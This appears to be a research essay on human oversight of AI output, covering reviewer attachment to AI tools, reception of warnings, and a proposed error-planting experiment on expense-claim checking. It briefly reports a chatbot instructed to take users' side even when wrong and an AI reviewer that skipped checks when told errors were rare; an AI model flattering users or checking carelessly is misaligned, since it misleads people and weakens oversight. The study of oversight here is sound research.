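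*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) is more informative because it measured whether reviewers accepted wrong code. Each of the 385 participants decided whether to accept a correct or incorrect revision, which the researchers labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect. Participants accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, as the reliance view would predict, since complex code takes more effort to check. However, the average across all participants could hide opposite effects of the label on reviewers who are attached to AI and reviewers who are hostile to it.

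### Noticing without acting

A reviewer can also see an error and let it pass. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) seems at first to show this. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each score on a five-point scale, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones. They told the participants that the AI could be mistaken, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores.

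The experts often recognised the planted errors. Given one planted error and one correct AI score, they agreed less with the planted one 77% of the time (an AUC of 0.77), compared with 50% for guessing. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, they caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct scores. That gives a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72, close to those of the hypothetical overseer C. They caught 55% of errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those that were two points off.

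Yet the experts seldom changed their own ratings. They revised 21% where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise bad output without changing their ratings.

This is weaker evidence of a failure to act than it sounds, because the experts had already given their own scores before they saw the AI's. If an expert gave a video a 4 for pacing and the AI gave it a 1, she could reject the AI's score by leaving her own unchanged, and revising hers would often have been a mistake.

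The reviewer of a pull request is in a different position from the worker because the error goes live if he approves the change despite his doubt. If he had first written down what the feature should do when a course is full, he could stick to his own judgement, as the experts did. Instead, he has to start an argument with a colleague about a line of code that works every time he tries it. To study whether reviewers notice errors without acting on them, researchers would need to design the task so that the easy way to let an error through is to do nothing, and then ask reviewers privately which errors they saw.

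### When a reviewer becomes a kind of worker

People who review AI-written code can end up helping to produce it. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) compared pull requests (proposed code changes) by AI agents and by people in the same GitHub projects. People took part in reviewing about 30% of each. Among the pull requests that received any review, people alone reviewed 8% of the agents' and 25% of the humans'. When people commented on an agent's pull request, 26% of their comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% when the author was human.

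A reviewer who tells an agent how to fix its code has seen part of the work being made and has contributed to it. When he reviews the code again, he is checking his own instructions as well as the agent's work. He may understand the code better than someone who sees only the finished version, or he may be satisfied once the agent has done what he asked. Duma and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers found errors, and their data do not capture approvals without a comment. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that the reviewers were stricter, that the code was worse, or that the reviewers were helping to write it.

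A reviewer who chose the tool also has a decision to defend. If he persuaded the company to buy the coding assistant, every serious error he flags is evidence against that decision, even when the code comes from a developer he has never met. In the flagging rule, this raises E, just as attachment to the tool does for a worker.

Pressure for speed can have the same effect without any attachment. If the company judges him by how many pull requests he clears in a week, each flag takes time he needs to meet his target, which raises F. If F rises from 1 to 4 while H stays at 4, he will flag only what he thinks is more than 50% likely to be wrong, instead of 20%. Adding an E of 3 earlier had the same result, so no one could tell from his flags alone whether he was protecting the tool or his target. *Owning Code in the Age of AI*, an essay on Mozilla.ai's blog, describes how the speed that makes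 AI valuable also pushes teams to treat review as a formality. If his bonus depends on how many features the whole team releases, he also shares the developer's interest in the assistant's output, and being evaluated together with a computer was what made students feel they were on a team with it.

A developer can also end up in a position close to the reviewer's. If she pastes in code that she has barely read, she knows little more than the reviewer about how it was written, though she still has to answer for it. Her company may then believe that an author and an independent reviewer have both checked the code, when nobody has checked it with an author's knowledge. The company could bring in a reviewer who did not choose the assistant and has no stake in the team's target, but he would need more time because he would also know less about what the code is supposed to do.

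## Whether warnings about the AI are believed

Overseers find some errors themselves, as when a reviewer doubts a line of code, but they also hear about errors from other people. Suppose a hospital in another city writes to a radiologist that the AI tool she uses to read CT scans tends to miss bleeds close to the skull, which she has never seen happen. Whether she believes the letter depends on what she thinks of both the sender and the tool. Her skill at spotting bleeds will not help her much in judging the warning.

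Whether she believes the warning affects what she catches afterwards. An overseer who expects more errors needs less doubt before she flags one, so a warning she believes could raise her catch rate on scans of this kind, even though her eyesight is no better. Her false-alarm rate would rise too, so believing a mistaken warning can also do harm.

### Criticism from insiders and outsiders

Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002), in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, gave Australians scripts in which either an Australian or a foreigner made negative or positive comments about Australia. Readers tolerated criticism from an Australian surprisingly well but became defensive when it came from a foreigner. The same happened when the group was university students. Psychologists call this the intergroup sensitivity effect.

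In *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, Hornsey and Imani (2004) tested whether criticism of Australia is better received from Australians because they know more about the country. They varied how much experience of Australia the foreign critics had. Foreigners who had lived and worked there for several years met as much defensiveness as those who had never been there, Hornsey told the University of Queensland (2004). People's views of whether the critic meant to be constructive did explain the effect. Australian critics could also be received less well if they lacked experience of the country.

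Thürmer, McCrea and Beck (2025) ran the largest cross-cultural test, reported in *Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures*. They had 2,207 people in Canada, China and Japan read four comments describing a nation's people as difficult to work with. Two comments were about the reader's own country and two were about another country. In each pair, one comment supposedly came from an insider (a compatriot of the people criticised) and the other from an outsider. Readers then decided how many lottery tickets to give each commenter as a bonus. Readers received half as many themselves, so giving fewer tickets also left them with fewer. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more favourably readers responded to insiders' criticism than to outsiders'.

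| Response to the comment | Reader's own country criticised | Another country criticised |
|---|---|---|
| Thought it more constructive | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Thought better of the commenter | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Felt it was less threatening | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Gave a larger bonus | 0.20 | 0.15 |

These effects are fairly small. The largest is also the least surprising, because the questions about constructiveness include whether the commenter cares about the country, and people naturally assume that a compatriot does. But the effect also appeared in the bonuses, not only in the questionnaires.

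The loyalty view does not easily explain the results in the right-hand column. Canadian and Japanese readers preferred insider critics even when they had no group to defend, as when a Canadian read a complaint about Japan. Chinese readers showed little of this preference when another country was criticised, and a stronger preference than the others when it was their own, which is closer to what social identity theory predicts. Sutton, Elder and Douglas (2006), in *Reactions to internal and external criticism of outgroups*, had already found the same preference among bystanders, in their case British people reading criticism of Australians. Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, expected that only people who identified strongly with a group would pay to punish its critics, but bystanders showed an even larger effect.

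Many people may simply follow a rule that you should criticise only your own side. In three experiments reported in *Rules of engagement*, Adelman and Verkuyten (2019) showed 1,581 Dutch people a story about a man whose poster blamed either the Dutch or refugees for the country's difficulties. Participants agreed more with the man when he blamed his own group, by 0.26 to 0.36 standard deviations, even though this meant agreeing less with Dutch critics of refugees.

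How strongly participants identified with the Netherlands made no real difference. Thürmer and colleagues likewise found no reliable effect of national identification. Neither result is conclusive. The Dutch participants averaged about 8.5 out of 10 on a single question, so few of them identified weakly enough to provide a comparison, and the identification scale in the three-country study was not very reliable (an alpha of 0.64). Still, if the radiologist throws the letter away, we can't conclude that she is attached to the tool, because a colleague who doesn't care about it might have done the same.

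### What makes an outsider easier to believe

If suspicion about motives is the main obstacle to believing an outsider's warning, removing that suspicion should help. *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* reports experiments in which the critic's group no longer had a significant effect once critics stated their intentions.

Liang, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *The intergroup sensitivity effect in mergers and acquisitions*, review other remedies. Groups are more receptive to criticism from outsiders who describe concrete behaviour, praise something else about the group, or admit to a similar problem in their own. Surprisingly, good arguments do not reduce the effect. The letter might therefore be more persuasive if it opened with "we use this tool too, and it missed four bleeds here in March" rather than a page of statistics.

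Liang and colleagues also tested the effect in a workplace scenario. Participants imagined that their firm had just bought a smaller one and that a colleague, Alex, was complaining about their firm's culture and leadership. They reacted more negatively if Alex came from the acquired firm, by 0.71 standard deviations in the first experiment (452 people) and 0.28 in the second (587 people), although they rated him as very much a member of their organisation in both cases. But Alex said "our workplace" in one version and "your workplace" in the other, so his wording may explain some of the difference.

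Insiders can lose their advantage over outsiders as critics. Liang and colleagues cite research showing that employees resisted criticism from a newcomer more than from an old-timer because they doubted the newcomer's attachment to the group. According to *Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism*, the advantage also disappears when people feel that their group is under threat, because they then suspect the insider's motives too. People in a department whose AI budget is under review may therefore dismiss warnings about the AI even from their own colleagues.

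The critics in all these studies were complaining about people. A missed bleed is a failure of competence, and Rösler et al. (2021) suggest that criticism of competence may provoke less defensiveness than criticism of morality, even when the critic is an outsider. The effect could therefore be weaker for a CT tool than for a nation.

### Four sources of a warning

The theory makes different predictions depending on who warns the radiologist.

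| Source of the warning | Prediction | What the experiments tested |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague who uses the tool | She takes it seriously, unless he is new or the department feels threatened | Critics of nations and workplaces, not of an AI |
| Outside auditor or regulator | She discounts it, however well the auditor knows the tool | Critics of nations and workplaces, not of an AI |
| Second AI | Depends on whether she classes it with the tool or as a rival | Human critics only |
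| The tool's own statement of doubt | She takes it seriously, as criticism from the inside | Warning labels and stated doubt, but not attachment to the AI |

The colleague has an advantage unrelated to groups, which is that he has seen the same tool used on the same scanners. An auditor's advantage is the power to make the hospital act. But the radiologist may follow a regulator's order to open every scan in full even if she thinks it foolish, and then she will probably read the scans quickly.

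The theory is hardest to apply to the second AI. Adelman and Verkuyten's participants were more willing to let a former refugee criticise refugees than to let a Dutch person do so. By the same rule, the second AI might count as an insider because it is also an AI, but it would be an outsider if the radiologist thinks of it as a competitor's product. She is unlikely to suspect the software itself of malice, but she could suspect the company that sells it. In the experiment on checking political claims, people preferred an AI to supporters of either party, which suggests that many would treat the second AI as neutral.

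### Warnings on the AI itself

Studies of warnings shown on AI systems provide more direct evidence, and much of it is discouraging. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the participant's side. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI. A third group also read that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth read all of this plus a statement that such behavior harms relationships and well-being.

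The plain AI label had no measurable effect. The two stronger labels lowered people's trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and their moral trust in it by 0.16 to 0.18. They did not reliably change how much people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change what people think of an AI without reducing its influence.

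That conclusion is a little too strong. The two labels reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09. These effects were not statistically significant, but they were almost as large as the reductions in trust in performance, which were significant. The data are also compatible with a reduction of up to 0.20, above the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. The evidence on making amends is firmer, at least for the longest label, where any improvement was probably below 0.09.

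Neither strong label changed how much people felt that the chatbot understood and cared for them. If an overseer's fondness for an AI rests on feelings like these, a warning could make her express more doubt on a questionnaire without reducing her fondness. But the participants were new to the chatbot and had no errors to catch.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of people using AI that could give them false information. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, a standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its advice on diagnoses. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that such disclaimers may fail because people stop noticing a message they see every day, or because they take it as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. The second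 reaction would make sense if people treat the disclaimer as an insider's frank admission.

Specific warnings seem to work better than general ones. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which telling people where an AI tended to fail helped them to check its errors and rely on it appropriately, in three kinds of task. Highlighting the words about which a model had low confidence has also changed people's behaviour. So "this tool misses bleeds close to the skull" should do more good than "this tool can make mistakes", whoever sends it. An overseer given a specific warning knows where to look, which could raise her sensitivity to errors, whereas a general warning can at most lower her threshold for flagging any output. Only one of the 18 studies measured sensitivity and response bias separately.

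### Defending the tool

Some people argue with a critic instead of just ignoring them. *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, by Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre, found in five experiments that group members put rebutting an outsider's criticism ahead of finishing their own work, even when the researchers paid them for the work. A radiologist who reacts this way might spend the afternoon writing a reply to the other hospital instead of opening the scans it mentioned.

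Letting people feel good about their group in another way may make them less defensive when outsiders criticize it. Thürmer and McCrea (2022) report in *Outgroup criticism motivates hostile retribution* that this reduced counterarguing and improved performance. Liang and colleagues, however, cite the same line of research as showing that it does not reduce the intergroup sensitivity effect. Both could be right if people argue less but still dislike the criticism.

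These experiments studied human groups, so applying their results to users who defend a favourite AI model is an extrapolation. Such users can also be right, so a researcher who counted their rebuttals would learn little about loyalty without knowing which criticisms were sound.

### Who hears about the problem

A warning can help only if someone gives it. In the first study of his thesis, Burt tested whether employees tell an internal auditor more than an external one. He recruited 85 office workers online who had dealt with auditors before, and asked them to imagine that an auditor was interviewing them about their firm's controls. The auditor was an employee in the same building for 38 of them, and worked for an outside firm across town for the other 47. In the scenario, all of them knew of four weaknesses that the auditor had not heard about, and they rated from 1 to 7 how likely they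 were to mention each.

| Weakness | To internal auditor | To external auditor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords to client data kept on sticky notes | 5.39 | 4.02 | 1.37 |
| Unauthorised changes to sales contracts | 5.73 | 5.00 | 0.73 |
| Discounts missing from customer orders | 4.36 | 4.21 | 0.15 |
| Meal expenses with no record of who attended | 4.97 | 4.70 | 0.27 |

Employees were more open with the internal auditor about the two serious weaknesses, while the difference for the two minor ones could easily be chance. Burt's test appears to treat each person's two answers about serious weaknesses as coming from two people, which overstates the certainty. Even with the most cautious correction, the gap for serious weaknesses is about 2.3 standard errors.

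Employees in both groups said they wanted to protect the company. Those facing the internal auditor thought speaking up would do that, while those facing the external auditor worried that the weakness would reflect badly on the company or affect the audit. The difference may depend less on who belongs to the group than on what each auditor does with the information. All of this was also hypothetical, and people who say they would report a colleague's sticky note may not do it.

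If the result carries over, a technician who notices that the CT tool has missed a bleed is more likely to tell a radiologist down the corridor than a visiting inspector, especially if the miss is serious. That could outweigh some leniency on the radiologist's part. Suppose the radiologist hears of eight problems out of ten and acts on 60% of them, while the inspector hears of five and acts on 80%. The radiologist deals with 4.8 problems on average and the inspector with 4. Burt (2014), in *Do Internal Auditors Have a Comparative Advantage Over External Auditors*, makes a similar argument for internal auditors, provided they are competent. But he studied disclosure and judgement in separate experiments with different people, so nobody both heard about problems and acted on them. The advantage might also disappear if the radiologist is known as the tool's champion, since the technician may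 expect her to take the news badly.

### Loyalty or experience

People who know a tool well may discount outside warnings because many of them are false, which is a better reason than loyalty. Suppose that a suspected fault has a 10% chance of being real, and that a colleague and an outside body would each warn the radiologist about 80% of real faults. The colleague also warns her about 5% of the faults the tool doesn't have, and the outside body, which tests an older version, about 40%. By Bayes' rule, the fault is 64% likely to be real after a warning from the colleague, but only 18% likely after one from the outside body. Even an overseer with no attachment to the tool should therefore give the colleague's warning much more weight.

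The bystander effect shows that neither this nor loyalty can be the full explanation. Canadians discounted foreigners' complaints about Japan, even though Japan wasn't their own country and they had no long record of such complaints to go on. Hornsey and Imani varied the critic's experience, but a study would need to vary the listener's experience to separate the two explanations.

A researcher could train some people on an AI tool for several weeks and others for an hour, and encourage a random half of each group to identify with it. Everyone would then receive the same specific warnings, some true and some false, from either a fellow user or an outsider, and would know that both sources had been right equally often. If experience explains why people believe outsiders less, that gap should disappear, and the people trained for weeks should be better at telling true warnings from false ones.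 If loyalty explains it, people who identify with the tool should still reject more of the outsider's warnings, including the true ones, however long they have used it. If people are just following a rule about who may criticise whom, everyone should discount the outsider's warnings about equally.

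## An experiment that would separate the three views

To separate the three views, researchers would have to increase people's identification with an AI without changing their pay or how accurate they expect it to be, then count the errors they catch. Nobody appears to have done this. The experiment proposed here would need about 750 people and two sessions of roughly an hour each.

Radiologists are too scarce for a study of that size, so the task should be one that most adults can learn in 15 minutes, such as checking expense claims. An AI compares each claim with its receipts and a one-page policy, then approves or refuses it and gives a short reason. Participants have to press a button to see the receipts, which lets the website log what they opened and for how long.

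Everyone checks the same 150 decisions, of which 30 are wrong. Ten of the errors are obvious, such as approving a $900 hotel room when the limit is $200. The other 20 are ambiguous, such as approving a dinner for one when the receipt lists two main courses. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends planting an error by working out the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy, and making one known change to it. The researchers should then sort the errors by how many a pilot group catches, because an error's size alone doesn't reliably predict whether people will notice it. The teaching experts studied by Dong and colleagues missed almost half of even the largest planted errors. For the ambiguous errors, a suitable catch rate in the pilot group would be about 60%.

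Some of the 120 correct decisions should look odd, such as approving a $40 coffee bill that turns out to cover a meeting of eight. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors, because a test that counts only the errors people catch rewards them for suspecting everything.

Half of the participants are workers, who can send the AI's draft of each decision or correct it. Each decision goes out under the worker's name. The other half are reviewers, who can approve each decision or send it back. They learn that an unnamed person prepared the decisions with the AI. In both roles, letting a decision through takes one click, and challenging it takes a click and a written reason. A random half of the participants in each role get the treatment that raises identification, which makes four groups.

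### Raising identification and nothing else

The treatment must be stronger than the team label that had no detectable effect in the 1996 desert-survival experiment, and it must exclude any shared result, which would give people a reason to agree with the AI. In the first session, participants in the identification groups could spend half an hour choosing a name and emblem for a team made up of themselves and the AI, writing about what the team stands for, and working through practice claims in which the AI says "we". The others would see the same practice claims, but choose a name and emblem for their own workspace and write about how they like to work. Their instructions would call the AI "the claims tool". All four groups would read that accuracy matters more than speed, because the scrutiny view predicts stricter checking only when the group values accuracy.

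Everyone starts with $12 and loses 20 cents for each error they let through and 5 cents for each correct decision they challenge. The AI's record never affects pay. Someone who approves everything would finish with $6, as would someone who challenges everything. Because a fifth of the decisions are wrong and a missed error costs four times as much as a false alarm, the most profitable threshold is about c = 0. A clearly positive c therefore means someone is too lenient for the stakes, which is how *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines over-reliance.

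Expected accuracy is harder to hold constant across the groups, and it can greatly affect how much a reviewer checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed drafts, 30% of which contained an error. It looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews when its instructions gave the error rate as 3%, but looked something up in every review when they gave the true rate. People may respond less mechanically, but even a modest difference in expected accuracy between the groups could be mistaken for an effect of loyalty.

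The groups should therefore see the same track record. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI, and the average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. In the expenses experiment, everyone could watch the AI handle 20 practice claims, four of them wrongly, and then read that about one in five of its decisions is wrong.

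A defender of the loyalty view could fairly object that attachment does harm partly by making people assume the AI is competent, and that announcing the error rate blocks this effect. To test this, the researchers could announce the rate to only a random half of each group and see whether identification has a larger effect on the other half.

Before the 150 decisions, participants answer questions about their identification with the AI, their trust in it and its perceived accuracy (how many of its next 100 decisions they expect to be wrong). The treatment should raise identification without changing perceived accuracy. If it changes both, the researchers cannot tell which one changed the catch rate. If trust rises but perceived accuracy does not change, identification may work through trust, so the main comparison should not control for trust.

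Participants have to answer all three sets of questions before they start checking, because somebody who has just caught 15 errors will think less of the AI. Ratings taken afterwards would partly reflect how many errors people caught, so they could not be used to explain that number. But asking people whether they identify with the AI may itself lead them to think of it that way. Giving the identification questions to a random half of each group would show whether answering them changes how people check.

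### What each view predicts

After the 150 decisions, everyone reads a true warning that another company using the same AI has found that the AI overlooks alcohol on restaurant bills. They then review twenty more claims, some with restaurant bills. The table shows how people whose identification the researchers raised compare with people in the same role whose identification they left alone.

| Measure | Loyalty view | Scrutiny view | Reliance view |
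|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, ambiguous errors | Lower | Higher | Same |
| Catch rate, obvious errors | About the same | About the same | Same |
| False-alarm rate | Lower | Same if they read more carefully, higher if they only flag sooner | Same |
| d′ (sensitivity) | About the same, or lower if they stop opening receipts | Higher if they read more carefully | Same |
| c (flagging threshold) | Higher | Lower | Same |
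| Time spent checking | Same or shorter | Longer | Same |
| Response to the warning | Open few extra restaurant receipts | Open at least as many extra receipts as the others | Same |

Suppose identification lowers the catch rate from 60% to 50%, and the false-alarm rate starts at 10%. If people have only become more reluctant to flag, their false-alarm rate should fall to about 6% while d′ stays at 1.53. If they are reading less carefully, the false-alarm rate might stay at 10% while d′ falls to 1.28. Either result would support the claim that identification does harm. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a change of the first kind, but toward more flagging. Language models that checked other AIs' work became stricter when they saw a detailed account of how it was done, but they did not get better at finding errors, so the extra rejections fell on correct work.

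The log of opened receipts would show whether participants checked the AI, which most studies don't examine. Blanchard and colleagues class six of the 18 studies they reviewed as examining whether people checked the AI, and only two as examining whether people doubted it. Participants could also privately rate how likely the decision is to be wrong on a random quarter of the claims. A high rating on a decision they let through would suggest that they noticed the error and kept quiet.

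The loyalty view would be weakened if identification rose, perceived accuracy didn't, and people still caught as many ambiguous errors as before. The scrutiny view is harder to refute because it is only the claim that identification *can* raise the catch rate. But the increase should appear in a team that prizes accuracy, so finding none there would count against the view. An increase matched by a rise in false alarms would also count against it, though less strongly, because it would reflect suspicion rather than careful reading.

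A reliable difference in either direction would count against the reliance view, even if its defenders replied that the treatment worked by raising trust, which their explanation already includes. If half an hour of choosing emblems raised people's trust without giving them any evidence about the AI, then identification contributed to the effect, and the reliance view leaves identification out.

The experiment includes both roles because identification could make reviewers stricter and workers more lenient. If identification raised the catch rate by five points among reviewers and lowered it by five among workers, the effects would cancel out in an experiment that ignored roles.

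### How many people it would take

Take a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50%, which the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If each person judged only one planted error, the number needed in each arm would be roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.10² ≈ 385

and a slightly more exact formula gives 388, or about 390. With 20 ambiguous errors each, fewer people are enough, though not 20 times fewer, because a careful person tends to be careful throughout. The intraclass correlation measures this on a scale from 0, where one person's judgements are no more alike than those of strangers, to 1, where they are all the same. At 0.2, the number of judgements needed increases by a "design effect" of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8. The experiment then needs 388 × 4.8 / 20, or about 93 people per arm.

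| Fall in catch rate | Planted errors per person | Intraclass correlation | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 50% | 1 | – | 390 |
| 60% to 50% | 5 | 0.2 | 140 |
| 60% to 50% | 20 | 0.2 | 93 |
| 60% to 50% | 20 | 0.02 | 27 |
| 60% to 55% | 20 | 0.2 | 370 |
| 30% to 25% | 20 | 0.2 | 300 |

The value of 0.2 is an assumption, but it is reasonable for a mixed group of people. The spread of scores in the last block of the heart-sound experiment implies a correlation of about 0.17. Data on airport security staff imply only about 0.02, perhaps because airports select and train them to a common standard.

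A starting rate of 60% may be optimistic, since the managers who reviewed an AI tool's drafts caught only about 41% of the planted errors, and Shi and colleagues' participants did even worse on questions that an AI had got wrong. If overseers catch 30% of the errors and identification lowers that to 25%, the same proportional drop as from 60% to 50%, the experiment needs about 300 people per arm.

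Comparing the roles also takes more people, because the researchers have to subtract one difference from another, and chance variation in all four groups adds uncertainty. To detect a 10-point difference between workers and reviewers in the effect of identification, each group needs about 186 people instead of 93, for a total of about 750. The larger sample would also make a null result more informative. With 93 people per arm, a result of exactly zero would be consistent with a true fall of up to 7 points. With both roles combined, there would be 372 per arm, and the same result would rule out a fall of more than about 3.5 points. That sample would also be large enough to detect a drop in false alarms from 10% to 6%, which takes about 170 people per arm if people differ as much in their false alarms as in their catches.

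### What a laboratory cannot reproduce

The treatment gives participants only half an hour to become attached to the tool. A radiologist who has used a tool for two years has defended it to colleagues, remembers the bleed it caught when she didn't, and may have built part of her reputation on it. If the laboratory produces half as much identification as a real job, and the effect is proportional, a 10-point fall on the job would be a 5-point fall in the laboratory, and the experiment would need four times as many people to detect it. A clear effect in the laboratory would therefore be much stronger evidence than a null result.

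Errors are also much more common in the experiment than in most jobs. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) compared how radiologists read the same mammograms in a clinic, where about 1% of cases showed cancer, and in a laboratory session, where half did. They missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. The settings differed in other ways, but research on visual search also finds that people miss more targets when targets are rare. People would therefore probably catch a larger share of errors in the expenses task than in a real office, but the comparison between the groups would still be fair because they all see the same share of errors.

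Participants working at home could also get another AI to do the checking. Anthis and colleagues blocked pasting to make this harder, but running the experiment in a supervised room is safer.

### Planting errors in real queues

Airports have planted errors in real work for years. Threat image projection is software that adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. The screener checking the X-ray presses a button when something looks suspicious and learns at once whether it was a test. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in tests where people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. A screener whose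 catch rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing such a test.

Ranking individual screeners with even modest reliability took about 100 planted images per screener. An experiment that compares group averages needs far fewer. The airport's system did not record usable false alarms, because screeners also stop bags for things like oversized bottles. Without them, nobody could calculate d′ or c, so a field test of the three views would have to plant odd-looking correct outputs as well as errors.

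The planted errors also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners judged that 34% of the planted images contained visible flaws or unrealistic scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Houston's crime laboratory has disguised its tests better. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts there recognised only 51 of 901 completed test cases as tests, some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer's. The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a test, which helps it improve the disguise. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time staff. Planting errors in an AI's output should take less labour, since no physical evidence has to be faked.

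To test identification in the field, researchers could work with a company that already calls its AI a teammate. A random half of its review teams would switch to calling it "the tool" for six months, with the same software, pay and targets. This is easier to defend than encouraging attachment in people who do safety work, because the switch should reduce the number of real errors that get through if the loyalty view is right. Each reviewer would then receive five planted errors and some odd but correct outputs over several weeks, few enough to stay near 1% or 2% of the queue. With five errors per reviewer, the study would need about 140 people per arm, or closer to 200 if results are correlated within teams (assuming teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05). A change of wording may barely alter an attachment formed over years, so the researchers would have to measure identification before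 and after the switch.

Planting errors also changes how people check. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a rare letter T among Ls. Adding trials with a T and feedback helped them find Ts in the other trials, especially Ts like the planted ones. In Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), inserted test cases changed people's threshold, but there was no convincing evidence that they improved sensitivity. Both arms of a field test should therefore receive the same planted errors, without immediate feedback, and the researchers should not assume that the company's catch rate would have been the same without the planted errors.

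The main ethical limit is consent. In 2021 the University of Minnesota apologised to the developers of the Linux operating system's kernel for a project that had tested them with deliberately flawed code. Its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) called the project "inappropriately designed". The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* now require developers' explicit agreement to such research. According to the guidelines, flawed patches waste reviewers' time, damage trust and put users at risk.

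Telling people exactly when a test will happen would spoil it, because they may take more care then. Evans and colleagues instead got written consent from 14 radiologists in advance, then slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into their normal work over nine months, under invented names. When a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report, they learned that the case was a test. None reported recognising one beforehand. An employer would also have to promise not to use individual results for discipline, or people would start looking for test cases instead of errors.

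Regulators may be open to such tests. *Human review*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator (ICO), lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to ensure that human review of AI decisions is meaningful. A company would need a second check that removes every planted error as soon as the reviewer has decided. That is simple when the reviewer is checking a finished expense decision, but much harder when the test involves workers, who may build a day's work on a planted error before anyone removes it. The field version therefore suits reviewers best, and evidence about workers would have to come mostly from the laboratory.
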